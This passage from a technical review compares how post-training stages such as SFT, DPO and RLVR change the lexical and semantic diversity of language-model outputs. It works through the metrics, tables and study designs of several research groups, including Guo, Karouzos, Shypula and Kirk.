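Code allows a more objective test, because one can treat a program's meaning as the results it returns. Shypula and colleagues adapted 108 programming-competition problems into open-ended tasks. Each task describes the input, for example a list of groups of four real numbers, without saying what to compute, so a model can write any program that accepts it. They then run each program g on the same L test inputs and record the results:

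S(g) = (g(t₁), g(t₂), …, g(t_L))

Two programs are semantically equivalent only if they return the same results on every input.

Suppose one program adds up a list of numbers with a loop, another uses the language's built-in sum function, and a third returns the largest number. On the lists (1, 2, 3) and (4, 0, 0), both adding programs return 6 and 4, and the third returns 3 and 4. Comparing outputs correctly groups the adding programs together, although their code differs. But if (4, 0, 0) were the only test input, all three would return 4 and count as the same program. Shypula and colleagues accept the risk of missing such differences because it can only make a model look less diverse than it is.

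Exact comparison can also overstate variety. A program that rounds its result counts as different from one that doesn't, though few people would call rounding a new idea. The test also ignores how a program reaches its result, so two sorting methods that always return the same list count as equivalent. That is reasonable for someone collecting programs with different purposes but wrong for someone collecting different solutions to one problem.

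Measuring diversity by running programs keeps tone, comments and variable names from affecting the score. Shypula and colleagues combine this measure with a check that each program runs without errors, and call the resulting score effective semantic diversity. The method can't be used on prose, because prose can't be executed.

### Language-model judges

For creative writing, Shypula and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, rate how far two stories overlap in concept and theme. They rescaled the rating to between 0 and 1 and subtracted it from 1 to get a distance. Unlike an embedding, such a judge can be told to disregard wording, though it may not follow the instruction well. Shypula and colleagues acknowledge that little research has examined whether language models reliably judge the diversity of text from other language models. They chose programs for much of their study partly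 to avoid this problem, especially since the judge may be weaker than the models it assesses.

For code, they tried ICE-Score, in which a language model rates the code, and found that it correlated strongly with temperature, as their lexical measure did. The model may therefore have been responding mostly to surface differences.

Cost also limits how many pairs a judge can compare. For each prompt, Shypula and colleagues drew 32 pairs, with replacement, from the 496 possible pairs of stories. If 31 of the stories are alike and one is different, only 31 pairs include the different one, and the sample has about a 13 per cent chance of containing none of them. Averaging over their 100 story prompts reduces this error, but the score for any single prompt is rough.

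### How well the measures match people

Tevet and Berant tested several measures on sets of texts in which they had controlled the variety of content. Each crowdworker wrote five responses to a prompt, as different as possible in content and structure, then picked one and rephrased it five times, keeping the content and changing the form. This gave one set with high content diversity and one with low, both with varied wording. There were 200 sets for each of three tasks: ending a short story, replying to an online comment, and completing a three-word prompt. Other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, with ten ratings per set.

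The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the high or low label. The figure in brackets is the share of sets that the measure would classify correctly with the best possible cut-off. Guessing would get 50 per cent.

| Measure | Story endings | Replies | Three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.57 (77%) | 0.34 (67%) | 0.33 (68%) |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.77 (90%) | 0.59 (79%) | 0.68 (81%) |
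| Human ratings of diversity | 0.85 (95%) | 0.63 (81%) | 0.78 (89%) |
| Human ratings of form only | 0.35 (65%) | 0.56 (79%) | 0.40 (68%) |

Sentence-BERT did much better than n-gram counts and came close to people on replies. BERTScore also uses a neural network, comparing texts token by token with BERT-style embeddings, but it did only about as well as n-gram counts on story endings (0.59).

In pilot studies, human raters gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor quality, so Tevet and Berant asked raters to judge quality separately and then ignore it. Raters also found it hard to separate form from content. When they were asked only about form, their ratings of the replies still correlated at 0.56 with the content label, although workers had written both the high- and low-content-diversity sets to vary in form.

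Tevet and Berant then built a larger collection, McDiv, with about 6,000 sets, and selected about 3,000 of them so that distinct n-grams did not correlate with content diversity. All the neural measures did worse on this subset. Khoriaty and colleagues report that Sentence-BERT's correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.73 on three-word prompts, from 0.68 to 0.53 on replies and from 0.75 to 0.63 on story endings. Some of Sentence-BERT's success on the full collection probably came from differences in wording that accompanied differences in content. But most of the correlation remained on the subset, which is good evidence that Sentence-BERT distance captures meaning to some extent.

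It is less clear how far this carries over to studies of preference tuning. Each test set contains five short responses written by people, while Karouzos and colleagues compare 16 model outputs that may be several paragraphs long. Tevet and Berant also used an older Sentence-BERT model, trained on NLI and similarity ratings, while Karouzos and colleagues use all-mpnet-base-v2. An encoder accepts only a limited length of text, so the vector for a long story may reflect only its opening.

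The main evidence that Sentence-BERT distance tracks content still comes from short human texts, despite more recent tests. The 2025 study of commonsense generation used GPT-4o instead of crowdworkers to label the texts. Khoriaty and colleagues used human labels, but on Tevet and Berant's sets. They found that the responses workers chose to rephrase in those sets tended to be unusually specific or dramatic. One low-diversity set consists of five versions of a basketball player scoring the winning point. Such story endings were less predictable to a base model than the endings in the varied sets (1.15 bits per byte against 0.98), so a measure that responds to how unusual a text is could give misleading results.

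### Progressive conditional surprise

Khoriaty and colleagues propose a measure that needs no embeddings. A language model predicts a text more easily when similar texts come before it. If a model's tenth answer is as hard to predict with the other nine before it as without them, the answers have little in common.

The measure works as follows:

1. Place the prompt and the n outputs one after another in the context of a base model, in this case mainly Qwen2.5-3B.
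2. For each output rₖ, calculate the surprise per byte given everything before it: aₖ = −log₂ P(rₖ | prompt, r₁ … rₖ₋₁) / (bytes in rₖ).
3. Repeat with the outputs in many random orders and average the results at each position.
4. Take the value at the last position, aₙ.
5. Multiply it by a coherence term C = 2^(−h), where h is the average surprise per byte when the base model reads each output on its own after the prompt.

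The score includes a coherence term, C, because random characters are always hard to predict. In a test on artificial sets of ten texts, random characters had an aₙ of 6.68 but a C of only 0.007, giving a score of 0.05. Paraphrases of one text scored 0.09, and a set of coherent texts of several different kinds scored 0.19. The term didn't always work. A set of different kinds of text with scrambled words scored 0.29, and a mixture of coherent and incoherent texts scored highest, at 0.41.

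There is some evidence that the measure detects more than repeated wording. On the McDiv subset where n-gram counts are useless, its correlation with content diversity was 0.64 for three-word prompts, 0.35 for replies and 0.32 for story endings. Sentence-BERT still did better on all nine content tests, and the new measure's classification accuracy was 3.7 to 21 per cent lower. Using a larger base model did not help. These results may overstate how well the measure works, because Khoriaty and colleagues chose the formula after seeing how it did on this benchmark.

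The measure also responds to format. In one test, aₙ rose steadily from 9.3 to 77.8 bits (in total, not per byte) as the number of formats in a set of 20 texts went from one to ten. The formats included haiku, recipe and computer code, and every text answered a request for a short piece about rain. A base model can learn from context that every answer is a bulleted list or that every story ends in a reconciliation, and a single score doesn't show which of these patterns made the texts predictable.

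Khoriaty and colleagues also applied the measure to each training stage of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. They sampled ten outputs per prompt and cut them to equal length. On 150 general instructions, the score fell from 0.48 for the base model to 0.33 after SFT, 0.29 after DPO and 0.28 after RLVR, so about three quarters of the loss came with SFT. Across individual prompts and stages, the scores rose and fell broadly with both EAD and Sentence-BERT distance. Wording and meaning therefore seem to have narrowed together in this experiment, and we can't tell from this agreement whether the loss was mainly in one or the other.

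None of these measures shows which ideas have disappeared. Karouzos and colleagues note that outputs could stay spread out by every statistical measure while a particular viewpoint vanished, or could look nearly identical while keeping the differences of opinion that matter most. To detect either case, researchers have to decide in advance what content to look for, as Mohammadi did with his customers' ages and nationalities and others did with the plots and emotional arcs of stories.

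## Findings that vocabulary widens while meaning narrows

Guo et al. and Karouzos et al. report that a model's vocabulary grows after post-training while its range of meanings shrinks. The two studies' designs have little in common, and in both, preference tuning accounts for only part of the change.

### Base and chat versions of six model families

Guo and colleagues took the model closest to 7 billion parameters from each of six families (Llama 3.1, Mistral NeMo, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Falcon and OLMo), the largest of which has 12 billion. Each base model and its chat version continued story prompts from Reddit, writing one story per prompt at a temperature of 0.6, which the researchers chose after a sweep. The chat versions had higher lexical diversity than the base models but lower syntactic and semantic diversity, and syntactic diversity fell more than semantic diversity. The researchers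 plot these changes without giving the values, so only the directions and a rough order of size are clear.

They do report scores for the six chat models and for stories people wrote from the same prompts. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more variety.

| Diversity on stories | Human stories | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 59.0 | 52.3 to 56.9 |
| Syntactic | 65.4 | 52.6 to 58.1 |
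| Semantic | 44.9 | 41.9 to 43.9 |

The chat models used a wider vocabulary than the base models, but a narrower one than people. Post-training therefore moved the diversity of vocabulary closer to the human level, while moving the diversity of sentence structure and meaning further from it.

The semantic gap looks small partly because of how the score works. Guo and colleagues embed single sentences rather than whole stories, average the cosine distance over pairs, and halve it. Sentences with nothing in common would score 50. In a pool drawn from thousands of stories, almost every pair comes from two different stories, so the score is close to 50 whichever model wrote them. The prompts alone score 44.2. A plot repeated across many stories would probably change the score very little. The finding that syntax narrowed more than meaning may therefore be partly due to the difference between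 the two scales.

Across the benchmark, which covers translation, summaries, dialogue and Wikipedia text as well as stories, lexical diversity had a correlation of −0.14 with semantic diversity, so it is almost no use for predicting how varied a model's meanings are. Syntactic and semantic diversity had a correlation of 0.55, which is consistent with both falling in the chat models. For stories alone, however, the correlation across the six chat models' published scores is about −0.6, and Falcon has the least varied syntax but the most varied meaning. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, but their scores don't support using syntactic diversity as a proxy for semantic diversity.

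More training of any kind may widen a model's vocabulary. Guo and colleagues tested OLMo at intervals during pretraining and found that its lexical diversity dropped early, as its output stopped being random tokens, then rose until the end, while its semantic diversity soon levelled off. Larger Qwen2.5 models had higher lexical diversity than smaller ones, but semantic diversity did not change between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers conclude that additional training enriches vocabulary at any stage, and they attribute the narrower grammar and meaning to alignment with human preferences.

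Comparing base and chat models can't establish that second claim, because the training that turned base models into chat models differed between families. According to the paper's overview of the models, Mistral NeMo and Falcon had SFT and no preference tuning, while the other four had SFT followed by DPO or PPO.

When Guo and colleagues added a request to "be as creative as possible" to the prompt, none of the three scores changed much, so the effect largely remained.

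### What DPO changed in OLMo

Guo and colleagues separate SFT from preference tuning only in the OLMo family. OLMo's developers ran SFT on Tülu 2, a collection of example answers, and then DPO on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset built from AI feedback. SFT had little effect on any of the three measures. DPO raised lexical diversity and lowered syntactic diversity.

Guo and colleagues report no change in semantic diversity at the DPO step. They plot the score but print no value for it. They then write that the results for all six families mirror those for OLMo, and semantic diversity did fall in the six families. Their account of the DPO step doesn't claim that DPO narrowed OLMo's meanings, although the comparison could easily be read that way. The DPO step is the only place where this study isolates preference tuning, and the evidence there is for a wider vocabulary and a narrower grammar.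 The evidence for narrower meaning comes entirely from comparing base and chat models.

### Sixteen answers to one prompt

Karouzos and colleagues measured per-input diversity in 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three Think models, three Instruct models and six RL-Zero models. Think models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, while Instruct models answer directly. Both lines have one model for each of the stages SFT, DPO and RLVR. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to RLVR on maths, code, instruction-following or general tasks.

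Every model answered prompts from 15 tasks, including news summaries, programming, maths, story writing and questions on contested values. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each model produced 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. The researchers deleted the Think models' reasoning before scoring, so the results cover only final answers.

Averaged over the tasks, Sentence-BERT distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi Score, which uses the same similarities, fell from about 3.4 effective outputs out of 16 to about 1.8. EAD rose on ten tasks in both lines, but on five it fell along with diversity of meaning: very short news summaries, school maths, algebra, and the two tasks that ask for a program.

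The contrast is sharpest for stories. EAD rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while Sentence-BERT distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi Score from 6.9 to 2.6. The final Instruct model had almost the same scores. With GPT-4.1 mini as judge, both models' stories beat the base model's in 97 per cent of comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that tuned models use varied vocabulary and phrasing to express semantically the same content.

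Some of the rise in EAD probably comes from fewer repetitive loops rather than more varied phrasing. Base models are prone to loops at low temperature, and loops lower a pooled n-gram count. The base model's 0.23 is one of the lowest scores in the study, and its outputs could run to 32,768 tokens. At its recommended settings, a temperature of 1.0 with narrower top-p sampling, it scored 0.36 on stories, still less than half the tuned models' scores. The RL-Zero models, which had no SFT or preference tuning, scored between 0.29 and 0.40 at the lower temperature and kept all of the base model's semantic diversity on stories.

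Comparing the Instruct model just before and just after DPO avoids most of this problem, because neither version is a base model. On stories, DPO raised EAD from 0.72 to 0.80 and lowered Sentence-BERT distance from 0.28 to 0.23. These changes are much smaller than those from the base to the final model, but they go in the same directions, and preference tuning alone produced them.

Sentence-BERT distance also changes with tone and format, so a second measure of meaning is useful. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), base and instruction-tuned models from several families wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". The researchers labeled each story's content and calculated the semantic entropy of the labels. The instruction-tuned models had substantially lower entropy than the base models under every prompting method, including one that asked for several stories at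 once. Larger tuned models usually had less variety than smaller ones, unlike the Qwen2.5 models in Guo and colleagues' test. This comparison does not show whether vocabulary widened.

### Losses at each training stage

The table gives averages over the 15 tasks, worked out from the scores that Karouzos and colleagues publish for each task.

| Model | Think: Sentence-BERT distance | Think: EAD | Instruct: Sentence-BERT distance | Instruct: EAD |
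|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| After SFT | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| After DPO | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| After RLVR | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

Most of the widening of vocabulary came with SFT, before either line had seen any preference data. DPO added a little more.

Karouzos and colleagues report each change in Sentence-BERT distance as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over tasks. The Think line lost 62 per cent at SFT and 4 per cent at DPO, then regained 4 per cent at RLVR, leaving 38 per cent. The Instruct line lost 38 per cent at SFT, 23 per cent at DPO and 5 per cent at RLVR, leaving 34 per cent.

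They describe the Instruct line as the one that collapses at DPO, although its SFT figure is larger, because Instruct SFT began from the Think model after its own SFT, not from the base model. Variety fell by 62 per cent in the first round of SFT and recovered by 24 in the second. DPO then removed 23, almost all of what the second round had restored, and RLVR removed another 5.

This makes the Instruct line's DPO step the best evidence in the study about preference tuning itself. Sentence-BERT distance fell on 14 of the 15 tasks, and EAD rose on 11 of those 14. DPO removed 63 per cent of the base model's diversity on questions about what a program will return (CRUXEval), 53 per cent on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news, and only 9 per cent on stories. On school maths, diversity rose by 21 per cent.

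Unlike the earlier stages, RLVR made the models' wording more uniform, with EAD falling on nearly all tasks in both lines. In the Think line, meaning became slightly more varied on most tasks. The largest gains were on news summaries (11 per cent of base diversity) and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems (9 per cent), and there was no gain on stories. In the Instruct line, RLVR narrowed meaning further on most tasks. On school maths, diversity of meaning fell by 37 per cent, more than cancelling the gain from DPO.

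Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the two models responded differently to RLVR because they started it with different amounts of variety. On their account, the Think model had almost none left, and with no penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour, it could return to answers that SFT and DPO had suppressed. The Instruct model still had some variety, and rewarding correct answers concentrated its output on the dominant method. They didn't test this explanation directly, and the 4 per cent gain is small compared with the variety the Think line had already lost.

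### The two-teacher explanation

The Think line's SFT data was about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Karouzos and colleagues argue that answers from two related teachers cover a small region of the possible outputs, and that a model trained on them learns to stay there. The Instruct line's roughly 2.2 million examples came from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. After SFT, its model had more variety than the Think model on every task except a few where the two were close. The Think line lost the most diversity on questions that allow several perspectives. It lost 78 per cent of base diversity on PRISM, a set of conversations about values, and 79 per cent on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

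The researchers also checked whether the models had seen the test prompts in training. They searched the training data for 13-word sequences from the tests and found negligible overlap for nine of the 15 tasks. The pattern was the same on those nine as on the rest, so memorised prompts are an unlikely cause.

No experiment varied the number of teachers, so these results don't show that it caused the difference. The two SFT datasets also differ in whether they include reasoning traces and function calling. Instruct SFT started from a model that had already narrowed, and the researchers acknowledge that its higher diversity may come partly from retraining such a model. A clean test would train the same base model on the same prompts with answers from one, two or ten teachers. The researchers leave experiments that change the data directly to future work, but they advise developers to avoid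 using only one or two teachers where variety matters. The advice is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation across two training lines in one model family.

Their explanation for DPO starts from the penalty that keeps the tuned model close to the SFT model. This penalty, the reverse KL divergence, is severe when the tuned model gives probability to answers that are very unlikely under the SFT model, and mild when it abandons answers that are plausible under the SFT model. The easiest way to raise the reward is therefore to concentrate on a few common answers. The formula for the optimum leads to the same expectation, because a small β makes the model give a moderately preferred answer almost every time.

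They argue that DPO changed the Think line less because its updates were smaller. In their account, a DPO update grows with the gap in implied reward between the preferred and rejected answers, and this gap is small in a narrowed model because both answers lie near its usual output. This doesn't fit the method as Rafailov and colleagues define it. When DPO begins, the tuned model and the SFT model are identical, so the gap is zero for every pair in both lines, and updates shrink as the gap grows. A weaker version of the argument could still hold, because raising the probability of one answer while lowering that of a very similar one would largely cancel out. The Think line may also have had little diversity left to lose.

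The Think models' answers may instead narrow because the models reason before answering. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the models skip the reasoning, and report that diversity didn't recover on any task. However, their published scores show recovery on some tasks. When the final Think model skipped the reasoning, its Sentence-BERT distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and from 0.09 to 0.22 on CNN and Daily Mail summaries.

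The summaries also got worse without reasoning. GPT-4.1 mini preferred the model's Reddit summaries to the human-written reference 38 per cent of the time with reasoning and 13 per cent without, so the added variety may consist largely of poor summaries. Skipping the reasoning left diversity roughly unchanged on most other tasks and reduced it for HumanEval programs. For tasks other than summarisation, the evidence supports the conclusion that the narrowing comes from the trained model rather than the reasoning step.

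The RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent of the base model's diversity on average, so rewarding checkable answers need not narrow a model much by itself. But these models also changed much less than the others in other respects. On school maths, they got between 50 and 61 per cent of answers right at the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for the final Think model. Training that changes a model's behaviour so little would probably also preserve most of its diversity.

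### Contradictions that remain

NLI diversity fell far less than Sentence-BERT distance. Across the 12 non-code tasks, its average fell from 1.03 in the base model to 0.93 in the final Think model and 0.86 in the final Instruct model. On stories, the base model scored 1.16, Think 1.12 and Instruct 1.02. Karouzos and colleagues interpret scores above 1 as net contradiction between outputs, and conclude that tuned models still write logically distinct stories even where their embeddings have converged.

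The scores don't fully support that reading. Unrelated sentences also score about 1, which is barely distinguishable from 1.02. Stories that share a plot can contradict one another in their details, so a high score fits sixteen versions of one plot as well as it fits sixteen different plots.

The same caution applies to the questions about values in PRISM, where the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. The researchers interpret the Instruct model's fall below 1 as a sign that both its stance and its phrasing had become uniform. But the two tuned models differ by only 0.09 on a scale that runs to 2, which is weak evidence for a difference in opinions.

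NLI diversity and the embeddings agree when a question has one right answer. On school maths, NLI diversity fell from 1.08 to 0.70 for Think and 0.73 for Instruct, which means many of the answers now entailed one another.

### Removed errors and narrowing among correct answers

A model that stops making mistakes will give more similar answers, which few people would count as a loss. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing on six tasks where a program can check the answer. They calculated Sentence-BERT distance over all 16 outputs, then over only the correct ones, for prompts with at least two correct outputs. If the base model's extra variety consisted of mistakes, the gap between base and tuned models should disappear in the second calculation.

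| Task | Base, all outputs | Instruct, all outputs | Base, correct only | Instruct, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 |

When only correct outputs are compared, almost the whole gap remains on IFEval, so the tuned models satisfy an instruction in fewer ways, but nearly all of it disappears on HumanEval. The researchers attribute 83 per cent of the loss to real narrowing on IFEval, between 57 and 64 per cent on the maths tasks, and under 10 per cent on HumanEval. They give 38 per cent for MBPP, but their scores imply about 62 per cent for Instruct and 65 per cent for Think, so the 38 per cent appears to be the share due to removed errors.

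The HumanEval result may understate the narrowing, because the two models' figures for correct outputs cover different sets of problems. Even with 16 attempts, the base model solved only 14 per cent of the 164 problems, so its figure rests on 23 problems at most, while the Instruct model's covers nearly all of them. The problems the base model solved are presumably easy ones with an obvious solution, which would make its correct programs look less varied than they would on the full set. GSM8K doesn't have this difficulty, because the base model solved 95 per cent of its problems at least once.

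Correct programs also became more varied in form and less varied in meaning, though on a smaller scale. Karouzos and colleagues also measured the subtree distance between these programs and the distance between their embeddings from UniXcoder, a neural network trained on code. During DPO in the Instruct line, subtree distance rose from 0.59 to 0.67 on HumanEval and from 0.68 to 0.78 on MBPP, while embedding distance fell from 0.17 to 0.11 and from 0.18 to 0.12, respectively. RLVR then returned subtree distance to about its post-SFT level. The increase in structural variety under DPO differs from the result for Guo and colleagues' stories, where sentence structure became less varied.

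The variety that remains among correct answers is useful because a common way to improve accuracy is to sample many answers and take the most frequent one, which helps only if the samples make different mistakes. On GSM8K, this majority vote added 24 percentage points to the base model's accuracy and 0.4 to the final Think model's, but the Think model was already right 93 per cent of the time and had little room to improve. Karouzos and colleagues offer a fairer comparison on the algebra problems, where an RL-Zero model trained on maths and the Think model without its reasoning both had an accuracy of about 49 per cent. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, against 7 for the Think model.

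## How study design decides which pattern appears

Most of the conflicting studies differ in several ways at once. Guo and colleagues, who found a wider vocabulary after tuning, used stories, a temperature of 0.6 and one output per prompt. Kirk and colleagues, who found a narrower one, used short summaries, a temperature of 1 and, for their main results, 16 outputs per prompt. Any of these differences could cause the conflict, and comparing the two studies can't show which one does.

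Two other studies hold more of the design constant. Sumita and colleagues ran the base and chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Qwen 2.5 with the same prompts, settings and measures. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, started from a single SFT model, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on instructions, and continued its training with four preference methods: PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) learns from pairs while continuing ordinary SFT.

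| Study | Models compared | Task | Outputs per prompt | Temperature | Measures | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | SFT and PPO | Summaries of Reddit posts | 16, also 1 | 1 | EAD, Sentence-BERT, NLI | Narrower | Narrower, with smaller losses across inputs |
| Shypula and colleagues | Base, SFT and preference-tuned | Open-ended programs, stories | 32 | Several | EAD on pairs, program results, model judge | Narrower | More variety among working programs |
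| Guo and colleagues | Base and chat, six families | Stories | 1 | 0.6 | Unique-n, Sentence-BERT | Wider | Narrower |
| Guo and colleagues | OLMo, SFT and DPO | Stories | 1 | 0.6 | Unique-n, Sentence-BERT | Wider | No reported change |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3, base and final | 15 tasks | 16 | 0.6 | EAD, Sentence-BERT, Vendi, NLI | Wider on 10 tasks, narrower on 5 | Narrower |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 Instruct, SFT and DPO | 15 tasks | 16 | 0.6 | As above | Wider on most tasks | Narrower on 14 tasks |
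| Sumita and colleagues | LLaMA 2, base and chat | Translation, summaries | 10 | 1 | Self-BLEU, embedding distance | Narrower (inferred) | Narrower (inferred) |
| Sumita and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, base and chat | Translation, summaries | 10 | 1 | Self-BLEU, embedding distance | No narrower (inferred) | Narrower (inferred) |
| Janiak and colleagues | SFT and four preference methods | Instructions, summaries | 16 | 0.1 and 1 | Average of EAD, Sentence-BERT and NLI | Not separated in the average | Sentence-BERT narrower, except under ORPO |

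Sumita and colleagues plot the diversity of the original models without printing the values, so the directions marked "inferred" come from their trade-off scores.

Semantic diversity fell in most rows, regardless of study design. The studies disagree mainly about lexical diversity, which fell in some experiments and rose in others, so a useful explanation has to account for that difference.

### Task

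Guo and colleagues think their results differ from those of Kirk and colleagues because the tasks differ. Karouzos and colleagues ran the same Olmo 3 models on many tasks, including summarizing Reddit posts, so their scores can help test this explanation. The table shows how the DPO step changed the Instruct model's scores on three kinds of summary.

| Summaries of | EAD before and after DPO | Sentence-BERT distance before and after DPO |
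|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.69, 0.71 | 0.27, 0.20 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.43, 0.53 | 0.22, 0.08 |
| News articles, very short (XSum) | 0.58, 0.51 | 0.28, 0.08 |

The task clearly matters, since the same training step made wording more varied in some news summaries and less varied in others. But Kirk and colleagues found less varied wording on Reddit summaries, while Olmo 3's wording became slightly more varied on them, so the task doesn't explain that disagreement.

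However, the two experiments used the same prompts to compare very different kinds of text. Kirk and colleagues trained a model specifically to summarise, whereas Olmo 3 is a general assistant. On the Reddit task, the 13 Olmo 3 models wrote 283 words on average, which is long for a summary of a forum post.

For programs, Shypula and colleagues found that preference tuning raised effective semantic diversity, whereas Karouzos and colleagues found less variety of meaning among correct solutions. The two studies set different kinds of coding problem, which complicates the comparison between them. Code still seems to offer the clearest case for a task effect, because a programmer can rewrite a program without changing what it does. Karouzos and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP, which specify what each program must do. All correct programs should therefore return the same results, and a test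 based on those results would give them a diversity of zero. Karouzos and colleagues instead measured diversity with embeddings, which respond to how a program is written. Shypula and colleagues left the program's purpose open, so two working programs could do entirely different things. A tuned model could write more uniform solutions to HumanEval problems and also produce a wider range of programs when the purpose is open.

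The two studies also adjust for quality differently, which can reverse a result. Suppose one model writes 16 programs, of which four work, and those four all do different things. Another model writes 16 working programs in four groups of four, and the programs within each group do the same thing.

- Among working programs only, every pair from the first model differs, so it scores 1. For the second model, 96 of the 120 pairs differ, so it scores 0.80.
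- If a pair earns credit only when both programs work and differ, and the total number of pairs stays at 120, the first model scores 6/120, or 0.05. The second still scores 0.80.

Karouzos and colleagues average over correct outputs only, so a model doesn't score higher by producing more of them. The effective semantic diversity measure used by Shypula and colleagues also depends on how many outputs work, so a more reliable model can score higher even if its working programs are more alike. On HumanEval, for example, the Olmo 3 base model solved under 2 per cent of problems at the first attempt, and the final Think model solved 88 per cent. HumanEval requires correct results, while Shypula and colleagues require only that a program runs without errors, so the gap in reliability was probably smaller in their experiment.

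### One prompt or many

Measuring diversity per input rather than across inputs can reverse the result for wording. Suppose an SFT model writes 100-word answers with 50 distinct words each, of which 25 are common words that appear in every answer and 25 are new each time. Sixteen answers then contain 25 + 16 × 25 = 425 distinct words out of 1,600, a ratio of 0.27, whether they respond to one prompt or to sixteen.

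Suppose preference tuning raises the number of distinct words in a 100-word answer to 80, but also makes the model return the same answer whenever it receives the same prompt. Sixteen answers to one prompt then contain only 80 distinct words out of 1,600, a ratio of 0.05. If 25 of those 80 words appear in every answer and the other 55 are specific to the prompt, one answer to each of 16 prompts gives 25 + 16 × 55 = 905 distinct words, a ratio of 0.57. Tuning has therefore narrowed the wording per input while widening it across inputs.

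The number of outputs sampled per prompt could explain why Guo and colleagues, who took one story per prompt, found a wider vocabulary where Kirk and colleagues found a narrower one. Kirk and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. With the same models, they found smaller losses of diversity across inputs than within a single input.

The explanation doesn't account for the results of Karouzos and colleagues, who sampled 16 outputs per prompt, as Kirk and colleagues did, but still found more varied wording after preference tuning on most tasks.

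The reported losses of semantic diversity differ so much in size partly because studies compare different sets of outputs. An across-input score compares responses to different prompts, and the prompts supply most of the variety, so the large fall in Sentence-BERT distance in the Olmo 3 stories would barely show in it.

### Temperature

Guo and colleagues found that raising the temperature increased lexical diversity in stories and only slightly reduced their relevance to the prompt. Syntactic diversity fluctuated for most models and fell for some, most clearly for OLMo and Falcon, which had much less pretraining than the others. Semantic diversity showed no consistent trend.

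This test measured diversity across inputs, so it does not rule out an effect of temperature on variety in meaning. At temperature 0, a program always takes the most likely token, so all its answers to one prompt are identical. Per-input diversity of meaning is therefore zero, but the across-input score can remain high because the prompts differ. Sumita and colleagues measured per-input diversity at 11 temperatures from 0 to 2 and found that higher temperatures generally increased it. Quality stayed fairly stable up to a temperature of 1 and fell sharply above it.

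Guo and colleagues found that most models kept the same rank as the temperature changed, and concluded that one fixed temperature was enough for their benchmark. But that ranking compares model families with one another, so it doesn't show whether the gap between a base model and its chat version is the same at every temperature.

Karouzos and colleagues provide a partial check. They sampled the Olmo 3 base model at its recommended settings (a temperature of 1.0 and top-p of 0.7) and compared the results with those at the settings used for all models in the study (0.6 and 0.95). The averages over 15 tasks were:

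| Base model | Recommended settings | Study settings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.51 | 0.42 | −18% |
| Sentence-BERT distance | 0.37 | 0.32 | −11% |
| NLI diversity | 1.06 | 1.03 | −3% |
| Vendi Score | 3.9 | 3.4 | −10% |

They conclude that temperature doesn't account for the diversity gaps in their study. This is convincing for meaning, because the recommended settings would make the base model more varied and the loss after post-training even larger. The settings matter more for wording. The average EAD of the final Think and Instruct models was about 0.58, but the average widening of vocabulary falls from about 0.15 to 0.07 when the base model uses its recommended settings. EAD still rises on most of the same tasks, eight for Think and nine for Instruct, compared with ten each at the study's settings.

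The researchers changed top-p as well as temperature in this check, and the two changes work against each other, so it doesn't isolate the effect of temperature. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 80 per cent and another 20. At a temperature of 1 with top-p of 0.7, the program keeps only the first token, since its probability exceeds 70 per cent. At a temperature of 0.6 with top-p of 0.95, the probabilities are 91 and 9 per cent, so the program keeps both. For this choice, the setting with the lower temperature allows more variety. On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the base model's Sentence-BERT distance was 10 per cent higher at the lower temperature. The check also covers only the base model, so it doesn't show how the tuned models would respond.

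Lowering the temperature usually shrinks the difference between two models without reversing it. Suppose an SFT model gives two words probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, and a tuned model gives them 95 and 5. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are about 94 and 6 for the SFT model and 99.7 and 0.3 for the tuned model. The gap between the models falls from 15 percentage points to under 6, but the tuned model is still more predictable. Temperature alone is therefore unlikely to make a tuned model's wording look more varied than that of a model with flatter probabilities. When a tuned model does look more varied at low temperature, a likely cause is repetition in the less-tuned model's text.

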